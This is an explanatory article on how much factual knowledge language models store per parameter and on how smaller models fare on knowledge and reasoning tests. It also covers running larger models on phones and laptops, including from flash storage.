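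There were 200 possible birth cities, so learning where someone was born takes log2(200), or 7.6 bits. All the details together come to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. After training, Allen-Zhu and Li checked how much probability a model gave to the right word wherever a biography stated a fact. The amount a model has learned about a birthplace ranges from 0 bits, if it gives all 200 cities the same probability, to 7.6 bits, if it gives the right city a probability of 1.

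Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per parameter. This was true of several designs and of sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and no model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. With a little extra training, the models could answer questions such as when a particular person was born, so they had not just memorized sentences.

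Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not reduce the knowledge stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture of experts with the same total number of parameters, even though the mixture used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

Useless training text did much more damage. When it made up seven eighths of the total, models learned one twentieth as much from useful facts that they saw 100 times. Starting the useful text with a special marker, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss to a factor of two.

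Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with random sequences of tokens. A model can often predict ordinary text from general patterns. If it gives the right answer to a multiplication problem, for example, it may have memorized the answer or worked it out. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. The researchers calculated

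memorized information = bits needed to record the text without the model − bits needed with the model's help

and trained on larger and larger amounts of text until this number stopped rising. It leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. With real text, the models memorized details until they were full, and then began to replace them with general patterns.

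Other experiments give different results. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and a method based on Morris and colleagues' and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) looked for the narrowest model that could memorize a dataset perfectly and found that the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This would mean that models store more bits per parameter as datasets grow, which can't continue forever because a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits.

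Two bits is the most useful figure for estimating what a model can know, since the invented biographies resemble real facts and the models could answer questions about them. But it was measured in small models under good conditions, and it could be wrong by a factor of two or more for a commercial model.

### How many facts fit in 10 gigabytes

Ten gigabytes can hold 10 billion parameters at 8 bits each. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, those parameters store 20 billion bits, enough for 420 million of the invented biographies, or about 2.5 billion separate facts. The table gives the results for other levels of precision.

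| Storage per parameter | Parameters in 10 GB | Knowledge per parameter | Total knowledge | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5 billion | 2 bits | 10 billion bits | 210 million |
| 8 bits | 10 billion | 2 bits | 20 billion bits | 420 million |
| 4 bits | 20 billion | 0.7 bits | 14 billion bits | 290 million |

Twice as many parameters fit at 4 bits as at 8 bits, but they store fewer facts in total. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that 4 bits was nearly always best for a model's general performance, so the best precision may depend on what the owner wants from the model. But Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models only after training, and a model trained with rounded parameters might lose less.

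A real model of this size would know fewer facts, because ordinary text repeats most facts far fewer than 1,000 times and contains a lot of junk. Even so, 20 billion bits is a lot. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. Their figure is a rough guess that allows less than one bit for each of 20.5 billion words. Shannon estimated that English text carries five or six bits per word, so the guess can be right only if most of the text is repetition or phrasing.

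Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a language model could store that much in 500 million parameters, which take up half a gigabyte at 8 bits each. Zheng and Meister's upper limit of 4 gigabytes would need 16 billion parameters, or 16 gigabytes. At these rates, a model takes up four times as much memory as the knowledge it stores.

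By the same rule, Byrnes's 10 gigabytes of learned information would need 40 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for a gaming card, and his 100 gigabytes would need 400 gigabytes. But he based his estimate on the size of a compressed language model, so it may already include some of this overhead.

### A test of obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested how much real models know. Li is the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI and is not the Li of the biography experiment. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Some ask when a museum, journal or bridge was founded or opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one paper, system, institution or colleague connected with their work. A model can't work out these answers from general principles.

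Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven levels. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh level contains the questions that none of the six could answer.

Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score roughly followed

score in percent = 24 + 16 × log10(parameters in billions)

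Making a model ten times as large therefore adds about 16 points. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores, and about nine in ten models should fall within 8 points of the line. The table applies the formula to the largest 4-bit model each device can hold. It does not allow for any facts lost in rounding.

| Device | Largest 4-bit model | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | 10 billion parameters | 40% |
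| Ordinary laptop | 13 billion | 42% |
| Graphics card in a gaming PC | 36 billion | 49% |
| RTX Spark | 192 billion | 60% |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 81%, so a phone-sized model gets about half as many answers right as the best models. The scores depend on how Li chose and grouped the questions, so they don't measure shares of all human knowledge.

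Among mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the number of active parameters 41%. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such a model can store facts in all its experts. A mixture of experts thus needs less bandwidth, but not less memory, than an ordinary model with the same knowledge. The comparison is less clear than these percentages suggest, though, because most of the models fell within a narrow range of 10 to 40 billion active parameters. When Li's method was used to estimate a model's size from its score, the typical error was only 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

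Whether a model knows a fact depends on how often its training text states it. Most texts that mention a famous bridge, for example, don't give the year it opened. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, they gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time.

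Letting a model reason before it answers does little to make up for missing facts. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised the average score by 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest on medium-difficulty questions and disappeared on the hardest ones, so reasoning seems to help a model recall facts it has stored without adding new ones.

### What an independent audit overturned

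Li designed the test mainly to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep those sizes secret. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In spring 2026, two outside researchers reran Li's code and found two serious problems.

One was the scoring, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the harder levels. Li's paper said these negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they tend to guess when they don't know the answer. It therefore understated the difference between small and large models, so the formula gave an enormous number of parameters for a very high score.

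The auditors also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Of these, 86 were about researchers who shared a name with someone else in the field, and 45 were about places or institutions whose names were not unique. One question was about the highest mountain in Bangladesh, where newer surveys had changed the answer.

Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 260 billion to 8.3 trillion. The auditors did not trust this number either, because they took the large change as a sign that the method was too sensitive to small decisions. Li agreed, and explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days. When Li tried other reasonable settings, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

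Li's revised version leaves out 89 flawed questions and no longer subtracts points for wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The scores and formula above come from this version.

One finding held up in the audit: among 96 open-weight models released up to April 2026, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. The auditors tested this by adjusting for differences between developers and model families, removing the reasoning versions, leaving out the models used to set the difficulty levels, and scoring in both ways. The change over time was never more than 0.4 points a month in either direction.

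The revised version covers 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a margin of error from −0.04 to +0.33. The data are therefore consistent with no change, but also with a gain of 4 points a year. That gain would raise scores as much as making a model 1.8 times as large every year, which would matter over a decade.

Refusals may also hide some progress. The revised test scores a refusal the same as not knowing the answer, and some newer models refuse much more often. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at the fifth level, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The comparison over time excluded both because they are closed models, but open-weight models may have changed in a similar way.

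### The densing law

Scores on reasoning tests followed a very different trend. Li collected developers' published scores for open-weight models on four well-known tests and calculated how much the scores rose each month for models of a fixed size.

| Test | Content | Models | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.0 |
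| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 2.0 |

A gain of 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond adds up to 24 points a year with no increase in model size. Scores have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to express this progress as a single rate. They define a model's capability density as

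density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 10 billion has a density of 5.

To estimate effective parameters, the researchers trained small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and used them to work out how the error in predicting correct answers falls as a model grows. These models were too weak to get meaningful scores on most tests, so the researchers used stronger open-weight models to work out how scores rise as the error falls. Combining the two curves gives an effective parameter count for any score.

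They applied this method to 29 open-weight models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density had doubled about every 3.3 months since 2023; Li cites a later figure of 3.5 months. In one example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched Mistral 7B, which is about three times as large, four months after Mistral 7B's release.

If density kept doubling every 3.3 months, a phone's 10-billion-parameter model would match a 120-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. In a little over two years, it would match a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

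The exact rate is doubtful because the largest reference model has fewer than a billion parameters, so every larger effective size is an extrapolation. The curve that links error to test scores also flattens near the top, where a few extra points can mean a huge increase in effective size. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

Longer training also raises a model's rating under this method. The method assumes that the reference models learn from 1 trillion tokens, but developers now train small models on far more. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. People who download a model benefit from this training without paying for it. But each further increase helps less than the one before, and developers can't keep tripling the data per parameter every year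 forever.

Part of the gain comes from using more computation per answer. Many recent small models write out long chains of reasoning, which uses each parameter many more times per question. A small model may therefore match an older, larger one on a test but take much longer to answer.

The improvement doesn't depend on this method. In data collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26% on GPQA Diamond in July 2024, about the same as guessing. Eight months later, EXAONE-Deep, a reasoning model of about the same size, scored 63%. For facts, however, Li's results rule out anything close to the densing law, under which scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Xiao and colleagues had not tested recall of obscure facts, so Li's results limit the law's scope but don't refute it.

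### How far home computers trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, with the best models overall. The card cost less than $2,500, and the models that fit on it matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, for example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

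Epoch AI warned that the true lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests. Its data show possible signs of this. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough for a phone, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 77% for the Claude model. Tuning could explain the difference, but so could a lack of knowledge, since MMLU-Pro covers many more subjects.

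The next table compares a phone-sized model, a model for a gaming card and GPT-5, a frontier model, all released in July or August 2025. The last column gives the score that Li's formula predicts from size for the two smaller models, and the measured score for GPT-5.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Li's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 4B (phone) | 61% | 52% | 34% (predicted) |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (gaming card) | 74% | 82% | 48% (predicted) |
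| GPT-5 (data center) | 85% | 87% | 77% |

The model for the gaming card was close to GPT-5 on both exams but probably stores far fewer obscure facts. The phone-sized model was well behind on everything except the science problems.

Epoch AI has since published figures for open-weight models of any size, including ones far too large for a home computer. It found that the best of these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The gap was about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture and six to seven months on cybersecurity. Models that fit on a gaming card can't be better overall than the best open-weight models, so they trail the best closed models by at least as much.

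Comments on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* point to tests that show longer lags. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model fails at it half the time. For Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, this time was 58 minutes in November 2025, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. One or two results like this could be chance, but they fit Epoch AI's warning.

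AI models that run on laptops improved considerably in 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists the best models that fit in a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory and gives their scores on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests.

| Model | Date | Memory needed | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | May 2024 | about 40 GB | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120B | October 2025 | 63 GB | 33 |
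| Gemma 4 31B | May 2026 | 17 GB | 39 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | May 2026 | 15 GB | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2026 | 81 GB | 47 |

The article concludes from index scores that the intelligence of laptop models doubles every 10.7 months. That claim means little, because a score of 20 doesn't represent twice as much intelligence as a score of 10. The scores also come from full-precision versions in data centers, and the article estimates that a 4-bit copy on a laptop usually scores 1 to 3 points lower.

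Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash have almost equal scores, although the DeepSeek model has 284 billion parameters, more than ten times as many. But Li's formula predicts that the Qwen model would score 47% on obscure facts and the DeepSeek model 63%. Someone who mainly wants help with reasoning could save 66 gigabytes of memory with the Qwen model, while someone who wants to look up facts might prefer the DeepSeek model.

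Small models can also work as coding agents, which edit files and run programs to complete a task. chetantekur reports in *The Model Interface Edge Weekly* that Laguna XS.2, which fits in a laptop's memory, scored 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents try to fix real software faults. The newsletter puts this in the same range as the models behind popular online coding services. Experience in daily use is more mixed. One LessWrong commenter with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B sometimes chooses Qwen, the smaller model, because it needs close supervision, which keeps the user familiar with the code, while still automating a lot of the boring work.

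### A small model that looks things up

If size limits knowledge more than reasoning, a developer could try to build a small model that reasons well and looks up most facts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls such a model a "cognitive core". In a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes it as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". A model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 2 gigabytes and would fit on most phones.

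Karpathy argued in 2024 that today's models are large because of how they are trained. Training rewards them for predicting arbitrary pages of the internet. Those pages mix examples of good thinking with facts, so a model has to absorb both. Karpathy thinks models have to grow before they can shrink, because he expects large models to help rewrite the text into better training material for smaller ones. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* reports his view that with ideal training data, even a model with 1.5 billion parameters could seem smart, though it might do worse on some standard tests.

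Phones and laptops can store enough text for a model to look facts up. The English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or some 27 gigabytes of plain text, which fits easily in the flash storage of most phones. A search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the user's question, and the model reads them during prefill. At the speed Xin and colleagues measured on a OnePlus 13, reading a passage of 1,000 tokens takes about two seconds.

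Facts take up more space as text than as parameters. One of the invented biographies takes up about 330 bytes as text, but a model can store its contents in 24 parameters, or 24 bytes at 8 bits each. The extra space hardly matters on a phone, because flash is much larger than working memory. The 420 million biographies that fit in a 10-gigabyte model would take up about 140 gigabytes as text, which a phone with 256 gigabytes of flash could hold.

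Looking things up helps most with rare facts, which small models lack. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which models relying on memory were unreliable on less popular facts, while retrieval succeeded. Retrieval also lets the owner correct or update a fact by editing a file, without retraining the model.

But a model that lacks a fact may guess instead of looking it up. On the harder levels of Li's test, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer to 89 to 97% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, and admitted ignorance on the rest. For Anthropic's Claude models, the average was 11%. Software can avoid this problem by searching on every question, which adds a few seconds each time. Training also makes a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini guessed 98 to 99% of the time, compared with only 3 to 4% for its small GPT-5 models.

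A harder problem is that a search program is useful only if the model can identify what to look up. A model can look up every pair of drugs a patient takes, because ten drugs make only 45 pairs, but it can't look up every theorem that might help with a proof or every old experiment that might explain a strange result. In Byrnes's example of the painting, someone had to mention the friend's old drawing before the person saw the resemblance. A small model with a search program would depend on such reminders much more than a model that had learned the material.

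Reasoning may depend on stored knowledge. The software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that a model may be unable to use a technique without retaining the examples from which it learned it. He also cites Anthropic research in which larger models had better abstractions. When asked about dogs, a small model used only a pattern for "dog", while a large model also had recognizable patterns for broader ideas like "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning needs many such ideas, a model with a few billion parameters may not have room for them.

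The progress of small models is evidence against a strict version of this argument. If reasoning needed a lot of stored knowledge, models of a fixed size could not have gained 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond while their knowledge of obscure facts stayed the same. But Li's test covers facts such as founding years and the careers of computer scientists. It doesn't measure how many worked examples or abstract ideas a model has stored, and those may well have increased.

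The same results show that developers have not yet built the cognitive core Karpathy describes. Small models have become better at reasoning, but they still know about as many obscure facts as older models of the same size, so they have not given up knowledge for better reasoning. Solenya, a company that writes about AI tools, considers the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 4B a cognitive core already. It bases this on the model's overall score on the Artificial Analysis index, which can't show whether the model gave up knowledge to reason better.

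A direct test would be to train two models of the same size on the same examples of reasoning, remove the obscure facts from one model's training text, and let both look things up. If the model without the facts reasoned better, that would strongly support Karpathy's idea. Until someone does this with models of useful size, the reasonable expectation is that lookup can replace much of a model's knowledge of names, dates and figures, but less of the background knowledge that helps it decide what to look for.

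### Forecasts for small models

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder expects a model as good as Claude Fable 5 to run on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory by early 2029. The forecast extrapolates trends in the Artificial Analysis index. It assumes that the frontier keeps advancing, that the best open-weight models stay about four months behind it, and that smaller models continue to follow. It doesn't rely on laptops improving, so it is conservative in that respect. But it covers only test scores, and Pateder expects equal performance on real work 6 to 12 months later, around the end of 2029.

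The densing law gives a similar date. Li's test puts Claude Fable 5 at roughly 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.1 to 11 trillion. A 16-gigabyte laptop can hold a model with 13 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so developers would have to fit the same skill into about 270 times fewer parameters. That would take about eight doublings of skill per parameter, or 27 months at 3.3 months per doubling. Counting from July 2026, the laptop model would arrive in October 2028.

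The date depends heavily on how fast density grows. If it doubled only every eight months, the same reduction would take more than five years and end in late 2031. Anyone who thinks that much of the past few years' progress came from longer training and tuning for tests has reason to expect a later date than Pateder does.

Li's formula predicts a knowledge score of 42% for the laptop model, compared with 81% for Claude Fable 5. Even if scores at a fixed size rose by 0.33 points a month, the highest rate consistent with Li's data, the laptop model would reach only about 52% by early 2029. It might match Fable 5 at reasoning, but it would have to look up many facts that Fable 5 has memorized.

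Ahmad Osman makes a similar forecast for gaming PCs in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026). Osman expects a single RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes of memory, to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 is a large Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, according to Li's test. The card could hold about 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so the forecast requires a 21-fold reduction in parameter count. If density doubled every 3.5 months, it would rise 35-fold in that time, so the forecast allows for a modest slowdown.

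*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a paper from Neil Thompson's research group at MIT, argues that models built or run with limited resources will eventually come close to the best ones because additional computing brings diminishing returns. Each further improvement at the frontier takes a larger increase in computing, so a developer with a small budget can catch up even while the difference in spending grows.

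Thompson's presentation *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training. One increases its spending 3.6-fold every year, while the other keeps spending $1,000 a year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing for the same money, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective computing therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the large developer's grows 14-fold.

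Suppose, as an illustration, that a model's avoidable error falls with the 0.15th power of effective computing. Starting from an error of 1, the difference between the two developers after t years is

difference = 3.9^(−0.15t) − 14^(−0.15t)

This gap is 0.14 after one year, 0.24 after three years and 0.11 after ten. The small developer falls further behind at first and then starts to catch up, because the large one has little error left to remove. Thompson finds the same pattern in test scores.

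The argument is less convincing than it may seem for AI on phones and laptops. Thompson limits the training budget, but not the memory of the device that runs the model. As its effective computing grows by a factor of 3.9 each year, the small developer would normally want to train larger models, but a phone's model still has to fit in the same few gigabytes. The argument also assumes hardware will keep getting cheaper, but the price of memory has recently risen sharply.

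A small difference in error rate can also matter a great deal. If one model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and another in 0.1%, the first has less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-step task without a mistake, while the second has about a 60% chance. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so two models look more alike as both approach that limit, even if one can do much harder work than the test requires.

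Li's results show no such diminishing returns on obscure facts. Each tenfold increase in model size has added about the same number of points, so a model of fixed size will fall further behind as long as the largest models keep growing and the questions remain hard enough to separate their scores.

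## Running models larger than the working memory

A phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM often has 256 gigabytes of flash or more, enough to store a model many times larger than its DRAM can hold. But flash is slow. *LEVER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical speed of phone flash at 5 gigabytes per second, a sixteenth of the speed at which a high-end phone reads from DRAM.

If a phone reads the whole model from flash for every token, the formula for decoding speed still applies, but with flash's lower bandwidth. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. With 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each, it takes up 10 gigabytes, so reading it takes two seconds per token, and a 30,000-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Wang and colleagues' measurements on a OnePlus 12 agree with this. Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.99 seconds per token to read flash and only 0.09 seconds for the calculations,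 and Qwen3-14B took 2.1 seconds per token in total.

Even a model that is only slightly too large for DRAM runs much more slowly than one that fits. Reading 4.8 gigabytes of parameters from DRAM takes 0.06 seconds, and reading one more gigabyte from flash takes another 0.2 seconds. To run a large model at a useful speed, a phone has to generate most tokens without reading most of the parameters stored in flash.

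### Apple's model in flash

AFM 3 Core Advanced, which Apple announced in June 2026, is the on-device model behind Siri's more expressive voices. It stores all 20 billion of its parameters in flash. Like a mixture of experts, it uses only some of them at a time, but it keeps the same experts for many tokens in a row.

According to Apple, a small dense network processes each prompt and selects a set of experts. The phone copies them from flash into DRAM, which already contains the shared experts that every request uses. The selected and shared experts together form an ordinary dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, depending on the task, and the processor decodes with it at the speed of DRAM. As the answer gets longer, the small network periodically selects experts again, and the phone loads any new ones. Each change moves little data because shared experts make up a high percentage of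 the active parameters.

The design comes from a method that Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*. They trained the language model together with a small predictor that selects the parameters most relevant to the user's instruction.

Apple has not said how many bits each parameter takes, but there is good evidence that it is about 2. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, recorded which files a MacBook Pro read while running the model, without opening the files. All 20 billion parameters were in one 4.95-gigabyte file, which is almost exactly 2 bits each. The model picked new experts about every 32 tokens, and the Mac loaded them in blocks of 294,912 bytes. Each block is 72 flash pages long, so reading it wastes very little.

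If an iPhone also uses 2 bits per parameter and reads flash at 5 gigabytes per second, loading 4 billion parameters (1 gigabyte) takes 0.2 seconds, and loading 1 billion takes 0.05 seconds. At 4 bits, both times would double. If the phone replaced all 4 billion parameters every 32 tokens, flash would add about 6 milliseconds per token. Reading the same gigabyte from DRAM takes another 9 milliseconds per token on an iPhone 18 Pro, so the maximum speed would be about 67 tokens per second. If the phone replaced all 4 billion for every token, the maximum would be less than 5 tokens per second.

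At 2 bits per parameter, the whole model takes 5 gigabytes, about as much as a 12-gigabyte phone can spare. The phone could almost hold it in DRAM, at the expense of other apps. On the Mac, Simon measured 2.0 gibibytes of memory in use just after a long request, including 0.7 for separate safety models. An open model of the same class took about 15 gibibytes. So far, Apple has used flash mainly to free memory for other apps, but the same design could run much larger models.

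Apple's published results for Core Advanced cover only speech and dictation, both with 1 billion active parameters. Human graders rated its voices 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the current system. For conversational text, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. Graders preferred its dictation 44.7% of the time and the previous system's 17.6% of the time. Apple's comparisons of written answers and image understanding cover only its smaller on-device model and its server models.

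Apple ran all these evaluations itself, as The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* points out. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* notes that the company had not disclosed benchmark scores, limits on input length or details of the training data. Apple promised a technical report with benchmarks for later that summer. In late October, Simon wrote that Apple had not published a model card, the usual summary of what a model is and how it performs.

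Simon also gave four models the same 20 math problems. Apple's model scored lowest but used about a third as much energy as the best open model. Twenty problems is a small test, and Apple tells developers in its guide not to use the model for basic math, code or logical reasoning. The test also can't show whether the low score came from the 2-bit parameters, the small number of active parameters, how infrequently the model chooses experts, or the training.

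### Choosing experts for every token

An ordinary mixture of experts picks new experts in every layer for every token. Each layer's choice depends on the output of the layer before, so the software can't determine which experts to read until the processor reaches that layer. The processor then has to wait for data from flash dozens of times per token.

Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, tested this on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. At 4 bits it takes up 20 gigabytes. Each of its 40 layers uses 8 of its 256 experts per token, so each token needs 320 experts. If none are already in DRAM, the phone has to read 566 megabytes per token. At 5 gigabytes per second that takes 0.11 seconds, so the phone could generate at most 9 tokens per second.

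In practice, the model generated 1.8 to 3.2 tokens per second while using 1.9 to 2.7 gibibytes of memory. In one run, the program loaded 319 gigabytes of experts in just over five minutes to generate 512 tokens. That is only about a gigabyte per second, so better software could probably make the model faster.

The phone can avoid some of this reading by keeping recently used experts in a cache in DRAM. Shams tested this by replaying the choices of experts from five recorded answers, discarding the expert that had gone unused the longest whenever the cache was full. A 512-mebibyte cache never contained the next expert required, while a 576-mebibyte cache contained it 39% of the time. The smaller cache had room for only 303 experts, and the model went through at least 312 different ones before reusing any, so each expert was discarded before it was used again. Discarding experts at random instead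 raised the smaller cache's success rate to 19%.

A larger cache gives limited help. A one-gibibyte cache held the needed expert about half the time. Even choosing its contents with full knowledge of which experts would be needed later would have raised that to only 68%.

The waiting also drains the battery. One 512-token answer used an estimated 1.9% of the phone's charge, including power for the screen, according to Apple's measuring tool. At that rate, a full charge would produce about 26,000 tokens, a sixth of the earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model in DRAM.

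Larger mixture-of-experts models are much slower still. Kimi K3 would fit in two terabytes of flash, but its active parameters take up 52 gigabytes, so a phone that read them from flash would need more than ten seconds per token.

### Predicting which neurons a token needs

A dense model has no experts to choose from, but it may still not need all its parameters for each token. In some models, most of the units in the feed-forward layers, called neurons, output zero for any given token. When a neuron outputs zero, the parameters that multiply its output contribute nothing, so the phone doesn't have to read them.

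Shams describes how *LLM in a flash*, a 2023 paper by Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues, used this. A small predictor guesses which neurons will be active, and the device loads only their parameters. It keeps those parameters from the last few tokens in DRAM, because the next token often needs many of the same ones. It also stores the parameters leading into and out of each neuron side by side in flash, so it can fetch them in one longer read. PowerInfer-2, a system for phones, goes further by doing the calculations for some neurons while it reads the parameters for others.

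Kundu, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Technology solutions targeting the performance of gen-AI inference in resource constrained platforms*, report that such methods make models 3 to 20 times faster, depending on the model and the baseline. But many current models use neurons that rarely output exactly zero, so a developer must either change and retrain the model or ignore small outputs, which can make its answers worse. The attention layers have no neurons that output zero in this way, so their parameters normally stay in DRAM.

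### Several tokens from each reading

Speculative decoding suits flash well because one slow read of the large model can produce several tokens. Wang and colleagues' Lever system keeps a small draft model in DRAM and the large model in flash.

The draft model writes a tree of possible continuations instead of a single one. If the large model disagrees with the draft's first choice for a token, it may still agree with another branch. The phone then reads the large model from flash, layer by layer, and checks all the branches in one pass. A larger tree usually produces more accepted tokens but takes longer to write and check. Lever estimates

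tokens per second = (1 + expected number of accepted tokens) / (time to draft + time to read and check)

and adds a token to the tree only if this increases the result. The 1 is for the token that the large model always supplies itself. Partway through the large model's layers, a predictor also removes branches that are unlikely to be accepted. This removed about half the drafted tokens and kept about 95% of those that the large model would have accepted, but it cut checking time by only 12%.

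In tests with three phones, four models and four kinds of task, Lever was on average 2.93 times as fast as reading the whole model for each token, and 1.5 times as fast as ordinary speculative decoding from flash. The speedup was largest on code and mathematics, where the next tokens are easier to guess. On the OnePlus 12, Lever generated 1.5 to 1.8 tokens per second with Qwen3-8B and 2.2 to 2.9 with Llama 3.1 8B, both slower than people read.

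Lever wrote only 3.4 to 5.5 tokens per second even with the large model entirely in DRAM, so reading from flash was not the only thing slowing it down. Checking a tree of 16 tokens took about 0.8 seconds, apparently excluding the time to read flash, while the calculation for a single token took 0.09 seconds. In principle, checking 16 tokens should take little longer than checking one. Phones can process prompts much faster than this, so better software might remove much of the delay.

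### Lookup tables

Some of what a model has learned stays the same wherever it is used. To process a name such as "Alexander the Great", a model uses several early layers to work out that the tokens refer to one person. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Engram, which lets the model look up the result in a large table instead. Most of the team works at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

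At each token, the software uses a hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic, to turn the last few tokens of the text into a row number. It fetches that row of learned numbers and adds them to the model's calculations at one layer. There are far more possible token sequences than rows, so different sequences sometimes share a row. Engram uses several hash functions because two sequences rarely share a row in all of them. The model also multiplies the fetched numbers by a number between 0 and 1, which it calculates from the wider context. This number can be close to 0 if the words mean something else in this text.

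The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can compute them before the first layer begins and fetch the rows while the processor works on earlier layers. Experts can't be fetched this early, because the model selects them during the calculation.

A table can't replace the rest of the model. Cheng and colleagues trained models with about 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and moved different shares of the inactive parameters from experts to a table. Prediction error fell from 1.725 with no table to a low of 1.711 with about a fifth of these parameters in the table. At about 60%, the model did roughly as well as with no table, and beyond that it did worse.

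In a larger test, a 27-billion-parameter model with a table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU than a mixture of experts of the same size. The gain was larger, 5 points, on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table leaves more layers free for reasoning.

DeepSeek's next model has 196 billion parameters in such tables, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar method at Alibaba.

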